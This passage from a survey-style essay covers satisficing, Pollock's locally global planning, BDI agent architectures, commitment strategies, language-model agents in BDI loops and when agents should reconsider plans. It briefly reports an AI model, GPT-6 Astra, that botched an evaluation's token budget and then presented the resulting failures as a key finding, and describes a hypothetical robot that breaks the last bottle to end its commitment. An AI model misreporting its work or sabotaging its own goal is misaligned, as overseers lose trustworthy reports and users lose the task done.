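In a simple version of this, a satisficer that doesn't know the distribution of offers starts with an aspiration level of 0.95 and lowers it by 0.05 after every offer it rejects, without calculating any probabilities. With offers between 0 and 1, it sees about 5.3 of them on average and nets 0.76, compared with 0.80 for the best threshold.

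Suppose that no offer is ever worth more than 0.7, and neither agent knows this. The agent that holds out for 0.8 will search forever. The satisficer rejects its first six offers because its level is still too high, but then the level drops enough for some offers to meet it. On average it nets 0.38, whereas an agent that knew the distribution would use a threshold of 0.53 and net 0.53.

Not knowing the range of offers hurts the satisficer in other cases too. If offers ranged from 0 to 2, the best threshold would be about 1.72, but this satisficer would take the first offer above 0.95. It would need many such searches to learn to start higher. In an artificial agent, the starting level and step size come from the designer or from training.

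A defender of maximising can add the agent's ignorance to the model. The agent would begin with a probability for each possible distribution of offers, revise these probabilities after every offer, and choose the best threshold given everything it might still learn. This is a coherent optimisation problem, but Conlisk's objection still applies because the new problem is harder than the one the agent could not solve.

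So the claim that satisficing is maximising with search costs is correct about which aspiration level is best when the odds and costs are known, but wrong about how a satisficer arrives at its level. Simon did not think the two views were opposed. He wrote that deciding which of two procedures is more rational usually takes a broader criterion that covers both. The comparison above used net expected value as that criterion, though the satisficer itself did not need to use it.

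### A laboratory test

The two accounts make different predictions. An optimal searcher who knows the distribution sets a threshold that depends on the cost of examining an option, but not on the number of options. *Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin, 2011) tested whether people behave this way.

They asked New York University students to choose among amounts of money written in words as sums, such as "four plus eight minus three plus two". Each sum had three or seven additions and subtractions, and each list had 10, 20 or 40 options. The values averaged about $4 and could not exceed $35. The instructions included a graph of the distribution, so the students had information that Simon's house seller lacks.

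In the first experiment, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best option almost 38% of the time and gave up an average of $3.12 per round, or 17% of the maximum. With 40 options and seven operations, they missed it 65% of the time and gave up an average of $7.12.

A final choice alone does not show how someone searched, so in a second experiment, with 76 students and 1,066 lists, the researchers also recorded provisional choices. Students could change their selection at any time during a two-minute round. The computer picked a random moment and paid whatever the student had selected at that moment, which gave students a reason to always select the best option they had found so far.

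If students work out options one at a time and remember the best, each new selection should be worth at least as much as the previous one. Almost 70% of the students followed this pattern in more than 90% of their selections. Caplin and colleagues then took the 68 students whose selections fitted the pattern clearly better than random ones, and estimated the value at which they stopped searching:

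| Options in the list | Stopping level, three operations | Stopping level, seven operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

A single level for each type of list matched about 86% of decisions to stop or continue with the simpler sums and about 78% with the harder ones, compared with 50% for random stopping. The students did not seem to stop after a fixed time, because those who found a high value at once finished quickly and those who changed their selection most often took much longer.

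Incomplete search explains the results much better than the possibility that the students examined every option but made mistakes in their arithmetic. Caplin and colleagues estimated how large these mistakes would have to be and simulated the resulting choices. With 40 options and seven operations, the simulated students missed the best option 44% of the time, while the real ones missed it 81% of the time. The simulated students also switched to worse options more often than the real students did.

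The students' levels were lower for harder sums, as optimal search predicts, because examining an option took more effort. But their levels also rose with the number of options, which optimal search does not predict. In the first experiment, which used the simpler sums, the estimated level was $10.05 for 10 options and $16.38 for 40. Although the sums were equally hard in both cases, the lower level would be optimal for a student who cared only about expected earnings if examining an option took about 32 cents' worth of effort, and the higher level if it took about 6 cents' worth.

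The students also departed from optimal search in the second experiment. The longer a student searched, the less likely a better option was to affect the payment, so the optimal level fell during the round. But a model with a falling level described the students no better than one with a fixed level. Caplin and colleagues suggest that people may satisfice by a rule of thumb that works adequately in many settings. In everyday life, for example, it may be worth exploring a long list further to learn what is available. The students may have brought this habit into the laboratory, even though they already knew the distribution there.

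This supports Simon's account of stopping more strongly than any account of how people set their levels. The researchers inferred the levels from what students did, and assumed that all students had the same level for a given type of list, apart from random variation. The students may not have had a number in mind. Other evidence is also mixed. In *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eye movements as they chose, and found a stopping rule that combined features of satisficing and optimal search.

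### Why plans are harder to compare

In these examples, someone else supplied the offers and sums as complete options. An agent that acts over time has to build its own options and can keep adding to them. Pollock's computer system, OSCAR, was an attempt to build such an agent. It has the general structure of a BDI agent.

Pollock, in *Planning Agents*, explains why such an agent can't simply search through a fixed set of finished plans. He can usually feed his cat by opening a can of food, putting the food in a bowl and placing the bowl in front of the cat. The plan fails if the cat is chasing a mouse, comatose or frightened by the dishwasher, and the possible exceptions are endless. Many planning programs relied on a human operator to list the conditions and effects of each action beforehand. Pollock objects that an operator usually can't know which ones to include without first solving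 the planning problem. OSCAR was meant to switch between planning and reasoning about facts, so that it would look into a question only when it came up in planning.

People also adopt incomplete plans. They may decide to fly to Los Angeles before looking up flights, or to make coffee without deciding whether to grind the beans or fill the machine first. Pollock regards this as good policy because they may later learn what they need to complete the plan, and because a plan with fewer details is less likely to conflict with new ones.

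In *Planning Agents*, Pollock still describes people as choosing between competing plans by their expected values. A plan's expected value is the value of its goals, discounted by the probability of success, minus the expected cost of carrying it out. In *Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents*, he argues that the comparison is not so straightforward. He still uses expected value to evaluate plans, but argues that a realistic agent cannot aim to find an optimal one.

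Comparing plans by expected value can mislead because plans differ in scope. Suppose a woman is deciding how to spend an evening. Dinner at a restaurant has an expected value of 8 and takes all evening. Dinner at home has an expected value of 6 but leaves time for a film worth 5. The restaurant is the better plan for dinner alone, but dinner at home and the film are worth 11 together, which makes them the better plan for the evening. A plan for her summer holiday may have an expected value of 50, but that is no reason to prefer it to dinner, since she can do both.

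If she compares plans for the whole evening instead, she may miss effects on the next morning, which may in turn affect the rest of the week. However long the plans she compares, extending them might reverse their ranking. She also can't settle the matter by looking for the most valuable plan of any length, because there may be no such plan if she can always improve a plan by adding another worthwhile activity.

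A decision theorist can reply that policies in an MDP avoid this problem. They all have the same scope, because each names an action for every state, and a finite MDP with discounted rewards has at least one optimal policy. This is a good reply where a designer can write down the MDP, and it shows that plans are hard to compare because they are incomplete. But an agent in an open environment always has incomplete plans, because a complete plan would have to cover more situations than the agent could list. Pollock's argument is therefore strongest as a claim about what a limited agent can aim for.

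### Locally global planning

Pollock's alternative is "locally global planning". The agent keeps a master plan, which combines all the plans it has currently adopted. It works on small parts of this plan, usually for one goal at a time, but judges each change by its effect on the whole. If M is the master plan and M′ is the plan after the change, the agent makes the change when:

EV(M′) − EV(M) > 0

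The planning is local because the agent changes only part of the master plan, and global because it evaluates the resulting plan as a whole. Suppose the woman already plans to watch a film at home one evening, and a friend suggests a concert at the same time. The concert has an expected value of 4, but she would miss the film, which is worth 5. Switching to the concert would lower the value of her master plan by 1, so she declines. If the concert were on an evening when she had planned nothing, she would accept.

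An agent deciding whether to go to a concert doesn't have to recalculate the value of everything she intends to do. The concert has no effect on next month's dental appointment, so the appointment adds the same amount to the plans with and without the concert and cancels out when she compares them. She needs to find only the parts of her master plan that the change affects. This is still demanding, and if she overlooks an interaction, she may accept a change that makes the whole plan worse.

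Improving a plan in small steps can also leave the agent with a poor one. Imagine an agent planning a business trip, with these expected values for the whole trip:

| | Hotel outside town | Hotel in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Go by car | 10 | 7 |
| Go by train | 6 | 14 |

The agent has so far planned to drive and stay outside town, a plan worth 10. Switching only to the train would lower the value to 6 because the agent would need expensive taxis, and switching only to the central hotel would lower it to 7 because the agent would have to pay for parking. An agent that considers one change at a time will therefore reject both, although making them together would raise the value to 14. The current plan is a local optimum, which means that no small change improves it even though a better plan exists. The order of planning also matters, because an agent that had started with the train would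 have chosen the central hotel and reached 14.

Pollock's rule allows an agent to change several parts of its plan at once. If the agent considers switching both the transport and the hotel, it will find a gain of 4 and make the change. But the right combination can be hard to find because there are so many. A master plan with 20 parts, each with one alternative, allows 20 single changes, 190 pairs of changes, and more than a million combinations in total. Checking them all would mean returning to exhaustive search.

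Pollock answers that the agent is not trying to find the optimal plan. In *Plans and Decisions* (2004), he describes decision-making as a process that has no precise target and does not terminate. The agent adopts a good plan provisionally, replaces it if it finds a better one, and follows its current plan when it is time to act. On this view, the traveller is not irrational to drive if it has not thought of the combined change, though it would be irrational to keep the old plan if it found the better one in time.

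This is a reasonable defence against the charge of irrationality, but it doesn't help an engineer whose agent keeps booking the wrong hotel. The engineer still has to decide which combinations the agent should try, for example by having it sometimes replan a whole trip from scratch. Locally global planning also doesn't determine how much effort the agent should spend trying them, which requires a more general rule for stopping computation.

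Unlike Simon's agent, Pollock's has no aspiration level, so it doesn't have to judge in advance what is good enough, and any improvement is worth making. But it has to assign probabilities and utilities to whole plans, or at least to the parts that change, whereas Simon's job-seeker needs only three separate minimum standards. A designer might combine the two approaches by using aspiration levels to find a first plan quickly, then improving it for as long as time allows.

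### First attempts by language-model agents

Whether today's AI systems stop too early is partly an empirical question. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly reasons in text, acts through tools such as a code editor, and reads the results. Epoch AI has tested such agents on its own staff's work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. That result alone does not show whether the agents stopped too early.

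A satisficer compares an option with an aspiration level and keeps searching if the option falls short. An agent that submits its first attempt at a task without assessing it isn't satisficing, though its work may look the same as that of a satisficer with a low aspiration level. Pollock's planner, unlike either of these agents, would keep looking for improvements.

An agent may also have high standards but misjudge its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment, from an earlier round of Epoch AI's tests, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models. Astra gave them too small a budget of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Raising Astra's aspiration level would probably not have helped, because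 it mistook a flaw in its experiment for a result.

More attempts may not lead to better work either. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best results achieved only 15% of the human technique's gains. The shortfall was not due to a lack of experiments, though the agents may have used them to test too few ideas.

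For some tasks, the first attempt is good enough. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their tests because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try. Always making a second chart would have cost more and improved little. The tests are small. The October round used six models and 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

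Researchers could separate these explanations by adapting the experiment on sums. After each attempt, an agent would state which version it would submit and how good it thought that version was. The researchers would vary the price of another attempt, and human graders would score all the versions without knowing their order. A satisficer would stop once the grade it gave its own work reached some level. If the agent's grades were much higher than the human ones, its judgement would need correcting before its stopping rule. The researchers could also make some agents continue after they had chosen to stop, to see whether the extra versions scored any higher. If they didn't, stopping had not reduced the quality of the agents' work.

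## Intentions that limit further deliberation

A satisficer stops deliberating once it accepts an option, but new options keep turning up while it carries that option out. If it weighed each one against everything it had already decided, it would get little else done. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that people avoid this by forming intentions, which settle questions for the time being and leave less to think about. Researchers in artificial intelligence adopted this idea in designing belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents.

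### What plans do for an agent

Suppose a lecturer has decided to attend a meeting at one o'clock. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) uses a similar case to show how a plan affects later reasoning. The lecturer now has to work out how to get to the meeting, and she can ignore options that would make her miss it. She can also plan the rest of her day assuming she will be there, for instance by arranging to give a colleague some papers afterwards.

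An agent's plans can limit her further deliberation only if they are consistent with each other and with her beliefs. Roughly, she should be able to carry out all of them together if her beliefs are true. The plans also have to be fairly stable, because a plan she reconsiders every few minutes saves her no thought.

Like Pollock, Bratman thinks that most plans should be partial. An agent may leave some hours of the day free, or decide on an end and leave the means open. For example, if she plans to spend all her cash at lunch, she can still plan to buy a book, because she may pay by card.

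But she has to fill the gaps at some point. Bratman's theory requires plans to be means-end coherent, which means that the agent adds as much detail as she thinks a plan needs, in time to carry it out.

Bratman's model differs from Pollock's locally global planning mainly in the stability of the agent's plans. Pollock's agent accepts any change that it finds would improve its master plan. Bratman's agent does not evaluate most changes that conflict with its plans, so it may miss improvements that Pollock's agent would have found.

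### The 1988 architecture

Bratman, Israel and Pollack used the theory to outline a design for an artificial agent, later known as IRMA (Intelligent Resource-Bounded Machine Architecture). The agent stores its beliefs, desires and adopted plans, along with a plan library of recipes for things it knows how to do but has not necessarily decided to do.

An expanded version of their book-buying example shows how the parts work together. The lecturer teaches until noon, has the meeting at one and collects her child from school at three. She has also decided to get a certain book today, but hasn't decided how.

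Her plan for the book is incomplete, so the means-end reasoner searches the plan library for ways to complete it. It finds two recipes, one for buying the book in a shop and one for borrowing it from the public library. The reasoner could have done this at any time that morning, but it has to do it by noon, when she must start walking somewhere.

The opportunity analyser proposes other options in response to changes in the agent's surroundings. For example, as the agent leaves the lecture hall, a colleague mentions that he has a spare copy of the book in his office. A friend then invites her to a long lunch across town.

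The compatibility filter checks all four options against her existing plans. The public library is too far away for her to be back by one, and the lunch would last until two, so the filter removes both. The bookshop and the colleague's copy pass.

Deliberation weighs the options that have passed the filter. The colleague's copy is free but full of his notes, so she chooses the shop. This choice becomes an intention in her larger plan and gives the means-end reasoner new problems, such as which route to take.

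At half past twelve the school calls to say that her child has a fever. Collecting the child now conflicts with the meeting, so this option fails the compatibility filter. But a second mechanism, the filter override, runs alongside the filter and checks for conditions that justify reopening a plan. These include her child's health but not lunch with a friend. The override therefore sends both collecting the child and attending the meeting to deliberation. She may still decide to attend the meeting, for example if her partner can go to the school.

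If she had instead found the bookshop closed, she would have had to drop that part of her plan. She would still have intended to get the book that day, so the means-end reasoner would have searched for another way. If the abandoned plan had served no larger intention, nothing would have prompted her to replace it immediately, but the desire behind it could still have led to a new plan when an opportunity came up.

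The design saves time only if checking an option is much cheaper than deliberating about it. Suppose that n options arrive, a check takes time f, deliberation takes time d per option, and a share s of the options reaches deliberation. The total time is then:

- without the filter: n × d
- with the filter: n × f + s × n × d

The filter saves time when f < (1 − s) × d, where f is the time needed to check one option, s is the share of options that pass, and d is the time needed to deliberate about one option. Suppose an agent has 40 options, each check takes one second, deliberation takes a minute per option, and a quarter of the options pass. The agent needs 640 seconds with the filter and 2,400 without it. If each check took 50 seconds, the filter would make the agent slower.

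One fast method is to check only whether two activities overlap in time and place, which a program can do in polynomial time for an important class of cases. Bratman and colleagues call such a filter "leaky" if it lets through incompatible options and "clogged" if it blocks compatible ones, and they accept some of both errors in return for speed. The override needs a similar compromise, because the agent loses the time saved by filtering if the override is very sensitive and misses important changes if it is very insensitive.

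### The Procedural Reasoning System and the BDI cycle

The 1988 paper describes what each component should do but gives no algorithms for them. The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which Michael Georgeff, Amy Lansky and others developed at the research institute SRI International in the 1980s, was one of the first working BDI systems. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, give its main loop, which in plain words is:

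```
set up the initial beliefs, desires and intentions
repeat:
    options  := plans that the events in the queue make relevant
    selected := deliberate(options)
    add selected to the intentions
    carry out the next action, if an intention calls for one now
    add new outside events to the queue
    drop desires and intentions that have succeeded
    drop desires and intentions that have become impossible
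```

A fully general version of this loop would be useless in practice, because the agent would have to prove logical consequences of its beliefs and might never finish. PRS therefore stores only simple facts about the present and relies on plans people have written in advance.

Later BDI languages such as AgentSpeak and Jason keep this approach. A plan rule in these languages has a triggering event, a condition on the agent's beliefs, and a list of steps. Two simplified rules for the lecturer might be:

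```
get(book) : shop_open          <- go_to(shop); pay; take(book)
get(book) : colleague_has_copy <- go_to(office); ask; take(book)
```

A step in a plan can itself be a goal, for which the agent selects another plan. An intention is therefore a stack of plans, with the plan for the current subgoal on top. According to *BDI Agent Architectures*, a survey by de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan (2020), many of these languages recover from failure automatically. If the shop has sold out, the agent tries the other rule. If no rule for the subgoal works, the agent returns to the parent goal and tries a different plan for that.

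Someone who misses a train can find another way because she remembers where she wanted to go. In *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, a set of panel statements by Georgeff, Pell and colleagues, Georgeff explains that conventional software runs each task with no record of why it is doing so. An ordinary subroutine therefore cannot recover from a failure in this way unless a programmer has written the recovery into it.

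Pollack points out in the same discussion that PRS does not require a program to follow Bratman's theory. A programmer can use it to build an agent that ignores options that conflict with its intentions, or one that considers every option. The deliberation step can also be very simple. De Silva and colleagues report that many languages choose arbitrarily among the applicable rules, or take the first one in the program.

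PRS gets much of its speed from using plans that the programmer writes in advance, which requires the programmer to foresee the situations the agent will meet. The agent avoids a long search through possible plans, but it has no plan for a situation the programmer did not foresee.

Rao and Georgeff describe OASIS, an air-traffic management system that was on trial at Sydney airport in 1995 with live radar data. It had one agent for each arriving aircraft and several others for tasks such as modelling the wind and sequencing the landings. Up to 70 or 80 agents ran at once. The sequencing agent calculated the best order of arrival and kept to it as long as the next aircraft could still make its assigned time. An agent following classical decision theory would have recalculated the whole sequence whenever the wind changed.

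Another PRS program diagnosed faults in the Space Shuttle's reaction control system, which fires small jets to manoeuvre the craft. The program had more than 100 procedures, and mission controllers wrote the ones specific to the jets. In an air-combat simulator, replacing Fortran rules with BDI plans cut the time to change a pilot's tactics from two months to less than a day. This is good evidence that people can modify such programs easily, but it doesn't show that the agents chose better. Rao and Georgeff report no figures on delays or fuel use for OASIS.

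### When an intention ends

The last two lines of the PRS loop drop intentions that have succeeded or become impossible. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque gave a logical account of this in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990), based on what they called a persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal p if:

1. it believes that p is not true now,
2. it has the goal that p will be true later, and
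3. it will keep that goal at least until it believes that p is true or that p will never be true.

Cohen and Levesque then define intending to do something as having a persistent goal of having done it while believing that one was about to do it. The belief condition rules out doing it by accident. They also allow a persistent goal to depend on a further condition. If the lecturer wants the book for a reading group, she can drop her goal when she learns that the group has disbanded.

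"Intention Is Choice with Commitment" uses an imaginary household robot called Willie to show how difficult it is to get commitment right. Asked for a beer, the first version agrees and then decides to do something else. The next version brings the beer even after its owner has said "never mind". The last version fetches the only remaining bottle, smashes it on the way and reports that its commitment has ended because success is now impossible. A rule that lets a robot drop impossible goals permits this behaviour, so the designer also has to prevent the robot from making its own goals impossible.

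Rao and Georgeff did not think that one account of commitment suits every agent. They defined three strategies and left the choice to the designer:

| Commitment | The agent drops the intention when | The lecturer and her book |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has succeeded | She keeps looking even if every copy has been destroyed |
| Single-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes success is possible | She stops if she no longer thinks she can find a copy |
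| Open-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or success is no longer among its goals | She also stops if she no longer wants the book |

In the logic Rao and Georgeff used for these definitions, an agent can have a goal only if it believes the goal is possible. An open-minded agent therefore also gives up intentions it no longer believes are possible. The sequencing agent in OASIS was single-minded.

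A single-minded agent is similar to one with a persistent goal, but they differ when the agent is unsure whether it can succeed. If the lecturer has no idea whether any copies are left, a persistent goal requires her to keep looking, because she does not believe that success is impossible. If she were single-minded, she would stop, because she does not believe that success is possible.

None of these conditions compares the intention with alternatives. If the lecturer is on her way to buy the book for €30 and learns that another colleague is giving away a clean copy, her intention is still achievable and she may still want to carry it out, so all three strategies would let her continue. Detecting the better offer is the role of the filter override.

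### Decision trees inside the deliberation step

A designer can use expected utility to make the choice in the deliberation step. *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (Rao and Georgeff 2013, first presented in 1991) shows how, using the example of Phil, a member of the US House of Representatives.

Phil believes that he can stand for the House again, stand for the Senate or retire, but he does not seriously consider retiring. He is certain to keep his House seat if he stands for it, and he values this at 200. He values winning a Senate seat at 300 and losing the Senate race at 100. If p is his chance of winning a Senate seat, standing for it has an expected value of 300p + 100(1 − p), which is more than 200 when p is above one half. Before deciding, he can hold an opinion poll, which will favour running for the Senate with probability 0.42.

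Suppose Phil's chance of winning is 0.6 after a favourable poll and 0.3 after an unfavourable one, and that the poll costs nothing. Standing for the Senate is worth 220 after a favourable result and 160 after an unfavourable one. Phil should hold the poll and stand for the Senate only if the result is favourable. With a 0.42 chance of a favourable result, this plan is worth 0.42 × 220 + 0.58 × 200 = 208.4, compared with 200 if he stays in the House regardless.

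Rao and Georgeff turn this decision tree into a model of a BDI agent by splitting it at each chance event. This gives four possible worlds, one for each combination of poll result and Senate result. Phil's beliefs cover every option in all four worlds, but his goals leave out retirement. His intentions include only the options that the calculation selects, so he now intends to hold the poll and act on its result.

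The decision rule in this design can be replaced without changing how the rest of the agent works. Under maximin, which selects the option with the best worst case, Phil would intend to stand for the House whatever the poll result.

Intentions also determine what goes into the tree. An earlier intention to become rich and famous could have led Phil to consider these options. If he had already decided to stand for the Senate, the tree would have no branches for the House. He would have less to calculate, but if he never reconsidered that decision, his expected value with the probabilities above would be only 185.2, which is 23.2 lower than with the full tree.

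An agent can therefore combine the two approaches, using its intentions to narrow the options and expected utility to choose among them. Pollack makes the same point about IRMA agents, which can use methods from economics to weigh the remaining options. The agent then chooses the best option it considered, which may not be the best one available.

### Are intentions just beliefs and desires?

Standard decision theory has probabilities and utilities but nothing that corresponds to an intention. A defender can argue that nothing is missing. On a simple version of this view, intending to go to the bookshop just means preferring that to any alternative and believing that one will go.

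Bratman replies with the case of someone who likes two bookshops equally and picks one. She now intends to go there, although she still wants to go to the other shop just as much. The belief and the desire can also occur without the intention. A man who is still deciding whether to order dessert may want it more than anything else on offer and predict from experience that he will give in. But he has not settled the question, so he has no reason yet to ask which dessert goes with his wine.

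Neil Sinhababu argued in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (2013) that desires combined with beliefs about means can explain the features Bratman attributes to intentions.

Rao and Georgeff give a more practical argument. If the world changes while an agent is acting, a program with only beliefs and desires has to choose again from scratch, and the world may change again before it has finished choosing. A conventional program continues as if nothing had changed. An agent needs a record of its chosen course of action to do anything between these two extremes.

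A decision theorist could include the agent's record of its current plan in the state of a Markov decision process (MDP). The policy would then assign an action to each combination of situation and current plan. This shows that the mathematics works without a third attitude besides belief and desire. But the program still stores its current plan and uses it to limit which options it considers, which is the role Bratman gave to intentions. Rao and Georgeff also say that an agent does not need a separate data structure for each attitude. So for a designer, treating the plan as part of the state mostly renames something the program needs anyway.

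### Can a past decision be a reason to act?

Another objection is that deciding to do something does not make it a better thing to do. Suppose a man decides to drive to work in heavy snow, although he has every reason to take the train. If his decision gave him a reason to drive, he could make a foolish act reasonable just by deciding to do it. Bratman called this bootstrapping and agreed that it is impossible.

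Bratman argues that intentions supply "framework reasons", which affect what an agent should think about. A man who has decided to drive has a reason to look for his snow chains and can ignore the train timetable. But the decision does not count in favour of driving. If he reopens the question, he should compare the car and the train as if he had not yet decided, apart from anything that has changed since, such as a parking space he has paid for. Driving is rational only if it was also reasonable for him not to reopen the question. Bratman thinks this depends on whether the man's habits of reconsidering serve him well in the long run.

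Keeping to a decision can be worthwhile even though the decision adds no value. For example, an agent has chosen a shop worth 10. A second shop is equally likely to be worth 8 or 11, and finding out which would subtract 2 from whatever the agent gets. If the agent keeps to its choice, it gets 10. If it investigates, it gets either 10 or 11 with equal probability, minus 2, for an average of 8.5. So it should keep to the first shop, even though there is an even chance that the second is better.

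Critics can reply that a generally useful habit does not justify sticking to a plan the agent can see is a mistake. This is a strong point against extreme stability. In the snow, the man may see at a glance that the road is closed, and then he gains nothing from his habit. The filter override exists for such cases. The argument for stability applies only when the agent would have to spend time and effort working out whether its plan was still good.

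The designer of an artificial agent can ask whether a program that treats its decisions as settled has higher expected utility than one that keeps reopening them, without having to resolve whether past decisions create reasons.

### Language models inside the loop

People write the plans that traditional BDI agents use, but language models can now write plans too. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends letting the model propose beliefs and draft plans, while the surrounding program adopts, monitors and revises them by explicit rules. For example, the program can require a feasibility check or a person's approval before a proposed goal becomes an intention.

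Recent designs differ widely in how much they use a language model. NatBDI, described in *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), expresses beliefs and plans in ordinary language, but people still write the plans. *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents* (Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to write plans that are missing from the plan library. *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson, 2026) uses one in most phases of the BDI loop.

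| Design | What the language model does | What the loop fixes |
|---|---|---|
| NatBDI | Judges whether a plan's condition follows from the agent's beliefs | The BDI cycle, which runs plans written by people |
| Ciatto and colleagues | Writes plans for a goal that has none | When to ask for a plan, which plan to select and how to run it |
| Lawton and colleagues | Extracts beliefs and a goal, finds or writes a plan, carries out its steps and revises the plan library | The order of the phases, the check after each step and the return to planning after a failure |

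Ciatto and colleagues tested their design on a simulated grid, where an agent with no plans had to reach its home but could see only the neighbouring squares. The model could generate new subgoals but not new actions. A good set of plans was short, with the agent stopping if it was home, moving there if home was next to it, and otherwise taking a step in a random free direction and trying again.

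With plans from GPT-4.1, the agent reached home in all five runs. It succeeded in three of five with Claude 3.7, two with DeepSeek V3 and one with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini produced the most plans general enough to reuse, so reusable plans were not necessarily effective. Five runs per model on one small task are too few to rank these models, which date from early 2025 or before. But the experiment shows that a conventional BDI loop can run plans from a language model without a person editing them.

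Lawton and colleagues argue that language models need such a loop because errors accumulate. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 30 steps without error only about 4% of the time. A check that caught every error and allowed one retry would raise the success rate to 99% per step and about 74% for all 30 steps.

Their own checks are weaker than that. About 90% of them test only whether the agent has stored a value under the expected name, not whether the value is correct. In one run, the agent had to work out how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to run to the Moon, but it searched for the speed of light instead of his running pace. The speed of light would pass such a check if it were stored under the expected name.

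Lawton and colleagues tested the agent on 53 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, calculations and reading files. The agent used Qwen3-8B, a small model, and answered 9.4% correctly in a single attempt. Starting with 52 plans saved from earlier runs gave the same score, although the agent came much closer on the Moon question, answering 16.95 when the correct answer was 17. With three rounds and feedback on wrong answers, it got 13.2% right at least once. Lawton and colleagues blame most of the failures on poor web searches and poor tool use. They did not test the same model without the loop, so the scores do not show whether the loop helped.

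Evidence from agents without a BDI loop suggests where one might be useful. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on 50 planning tasks, ten of them impossible. A hidden formal model of each task checked every action. The best combination of model and method solved 78% of the solvable tasks by submitting a complete plan in advance. When the agents acted step by step and a single invalid action ended the attempt, none solved more than 40%. Across 1,800 attempts, the systems recognised impossible tasks less than 10% of the time.

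An agent that can't recognise impossible tasks behaves as if it were blindly committed, and continues until it makes a fatal mistake or runs out of time. A BDI loop would drop an intention once the agent believed that success was impossible. But if the same language model supplies that belief, the loop will probably keep impossible intentions too. A separate planning program could supply it for tasks with a formal description. The tests included some older models, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Results varied more between models than between the methods built around them, so using a better model may help more than improving the loop.

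Few designs implement commitment in full. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) compares ten older architectures with 42 recent systems and eight general frameworks for building agents. Some of the recent systems store explicit intentions, and others detect when an agent departs from its plan or revise the plan. None combines rules for continuing, reconsidering, delegating, suspending and abandoning an intention in a form that developers could reuse. Fan and Lan describe their ratings as provisional because only one person assigned them. They also cite studies in which language-model agents drifted from their goals, and others in which agents settled too early on a wrong approach. A rule that only made agents more persistent would reduce the drift but could make the early mistakes harder to correct.

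## When an agent should reconsider its plan

An agent should drop a plan that has become impossible. More often, the plan would still work but something has changed, and the agent must decide whether the change is worth thinking about. Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it reopens its plan to consider a conflicting option, and bold when it ignores the option and carries on. Their example of a repair robot, Rosie, shows that either approach can be a mistake.

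### Rosie's repairs

Rosie has several pieces of computer equipment to repair, starting with a terminal whose display isn't working. Picture tubes burn out regularly, so Rosie assumes that this one has and brings a replacement. There are six versions of what happens next:

| What Rosie finds | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is off | Reconsiders | Turns up the contrast, which is much cheaper than a new tube. Caution pays. |
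| The old tube is repairable, and repairing it is slightly better | Reconsiders | Repairs the tube, but weighing the options cost more than it gained. Caution doesn't pay. |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders | Replaces the tube as planned, after wasting time. Caution doesn't pay. |
| A spare tube of an inferior kind | Carries on | Would have kept to the plan anyway. Boldness pays. |
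| A slightly better spare tube, and time to compare the two | Carries on | Misses an improvement that was worth the thought. Boldness doesn't pay. |
| A slightly better spare tube, but comparing them would delay important work | Carries on | Uses the worse tube and saves more than that costs. Boldness pays. |

In the last case, Rosie uses the worse tube, but would have chosen the better one if the robot had deliberated. Bratman and colleagues say this does not count against the robot's design, because deliberating and then switching would have been worse overall than carrying on.

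Rosie can't be sure which case it is in without deliberating, so the designer has to choose a general policy. Suppose that reconsidering takes four minutes, and that one time in five it leads to a repair that saves 30 minutes. The average saving is six minutes, so always reconsidering gains an average of two minutes per job, even though it wastes time on four jobs out of five. If it helped only one time in ten, the average saving would be three minutes, less than the time spent reconsidering, and Rosie should carry on with its plan.

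### Why the filter makes mistakes

An ideal filter override would let an incompatible option through exactly when deliberating about it would lead to a worthwhile change of plan. But then the agent would not need to deliberate about the option, because it could immediately adopt any option that triggered the override.

Cariani also argues, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, that if a test requiring little computation always predicted the result of deliberation, the agent could use the test and skip deliberation.

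The argument does not prove that such a test is impossible, since a program that only has to pick the larger of two numbers has one and needs no separate filter. But when deliberation has to weigh many considerations, a test that saves time by ignoring some of them will sometimes give the wrong answer, so the designer has to trade off fruitless deliberation against missed opportunities.

Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might eventually adjust its own override. Making the override less sensitive would be easier than making it more sensitive, because an agent can readily count the times it deliberated without changing its plan, but to count the good options it ignored, it would have to go back and evaluate them.

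### The Tileworld

Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built a simulated world called the Tileworld in 1990 to test such trade-offs. An agent moves around a grid, avoiding obstacles and pushing tiles into holes. Each hole has a score, which the agent earns by filling the hole completely. Holes appear and disappear while the agent is working, and the experimenter controls how fast.

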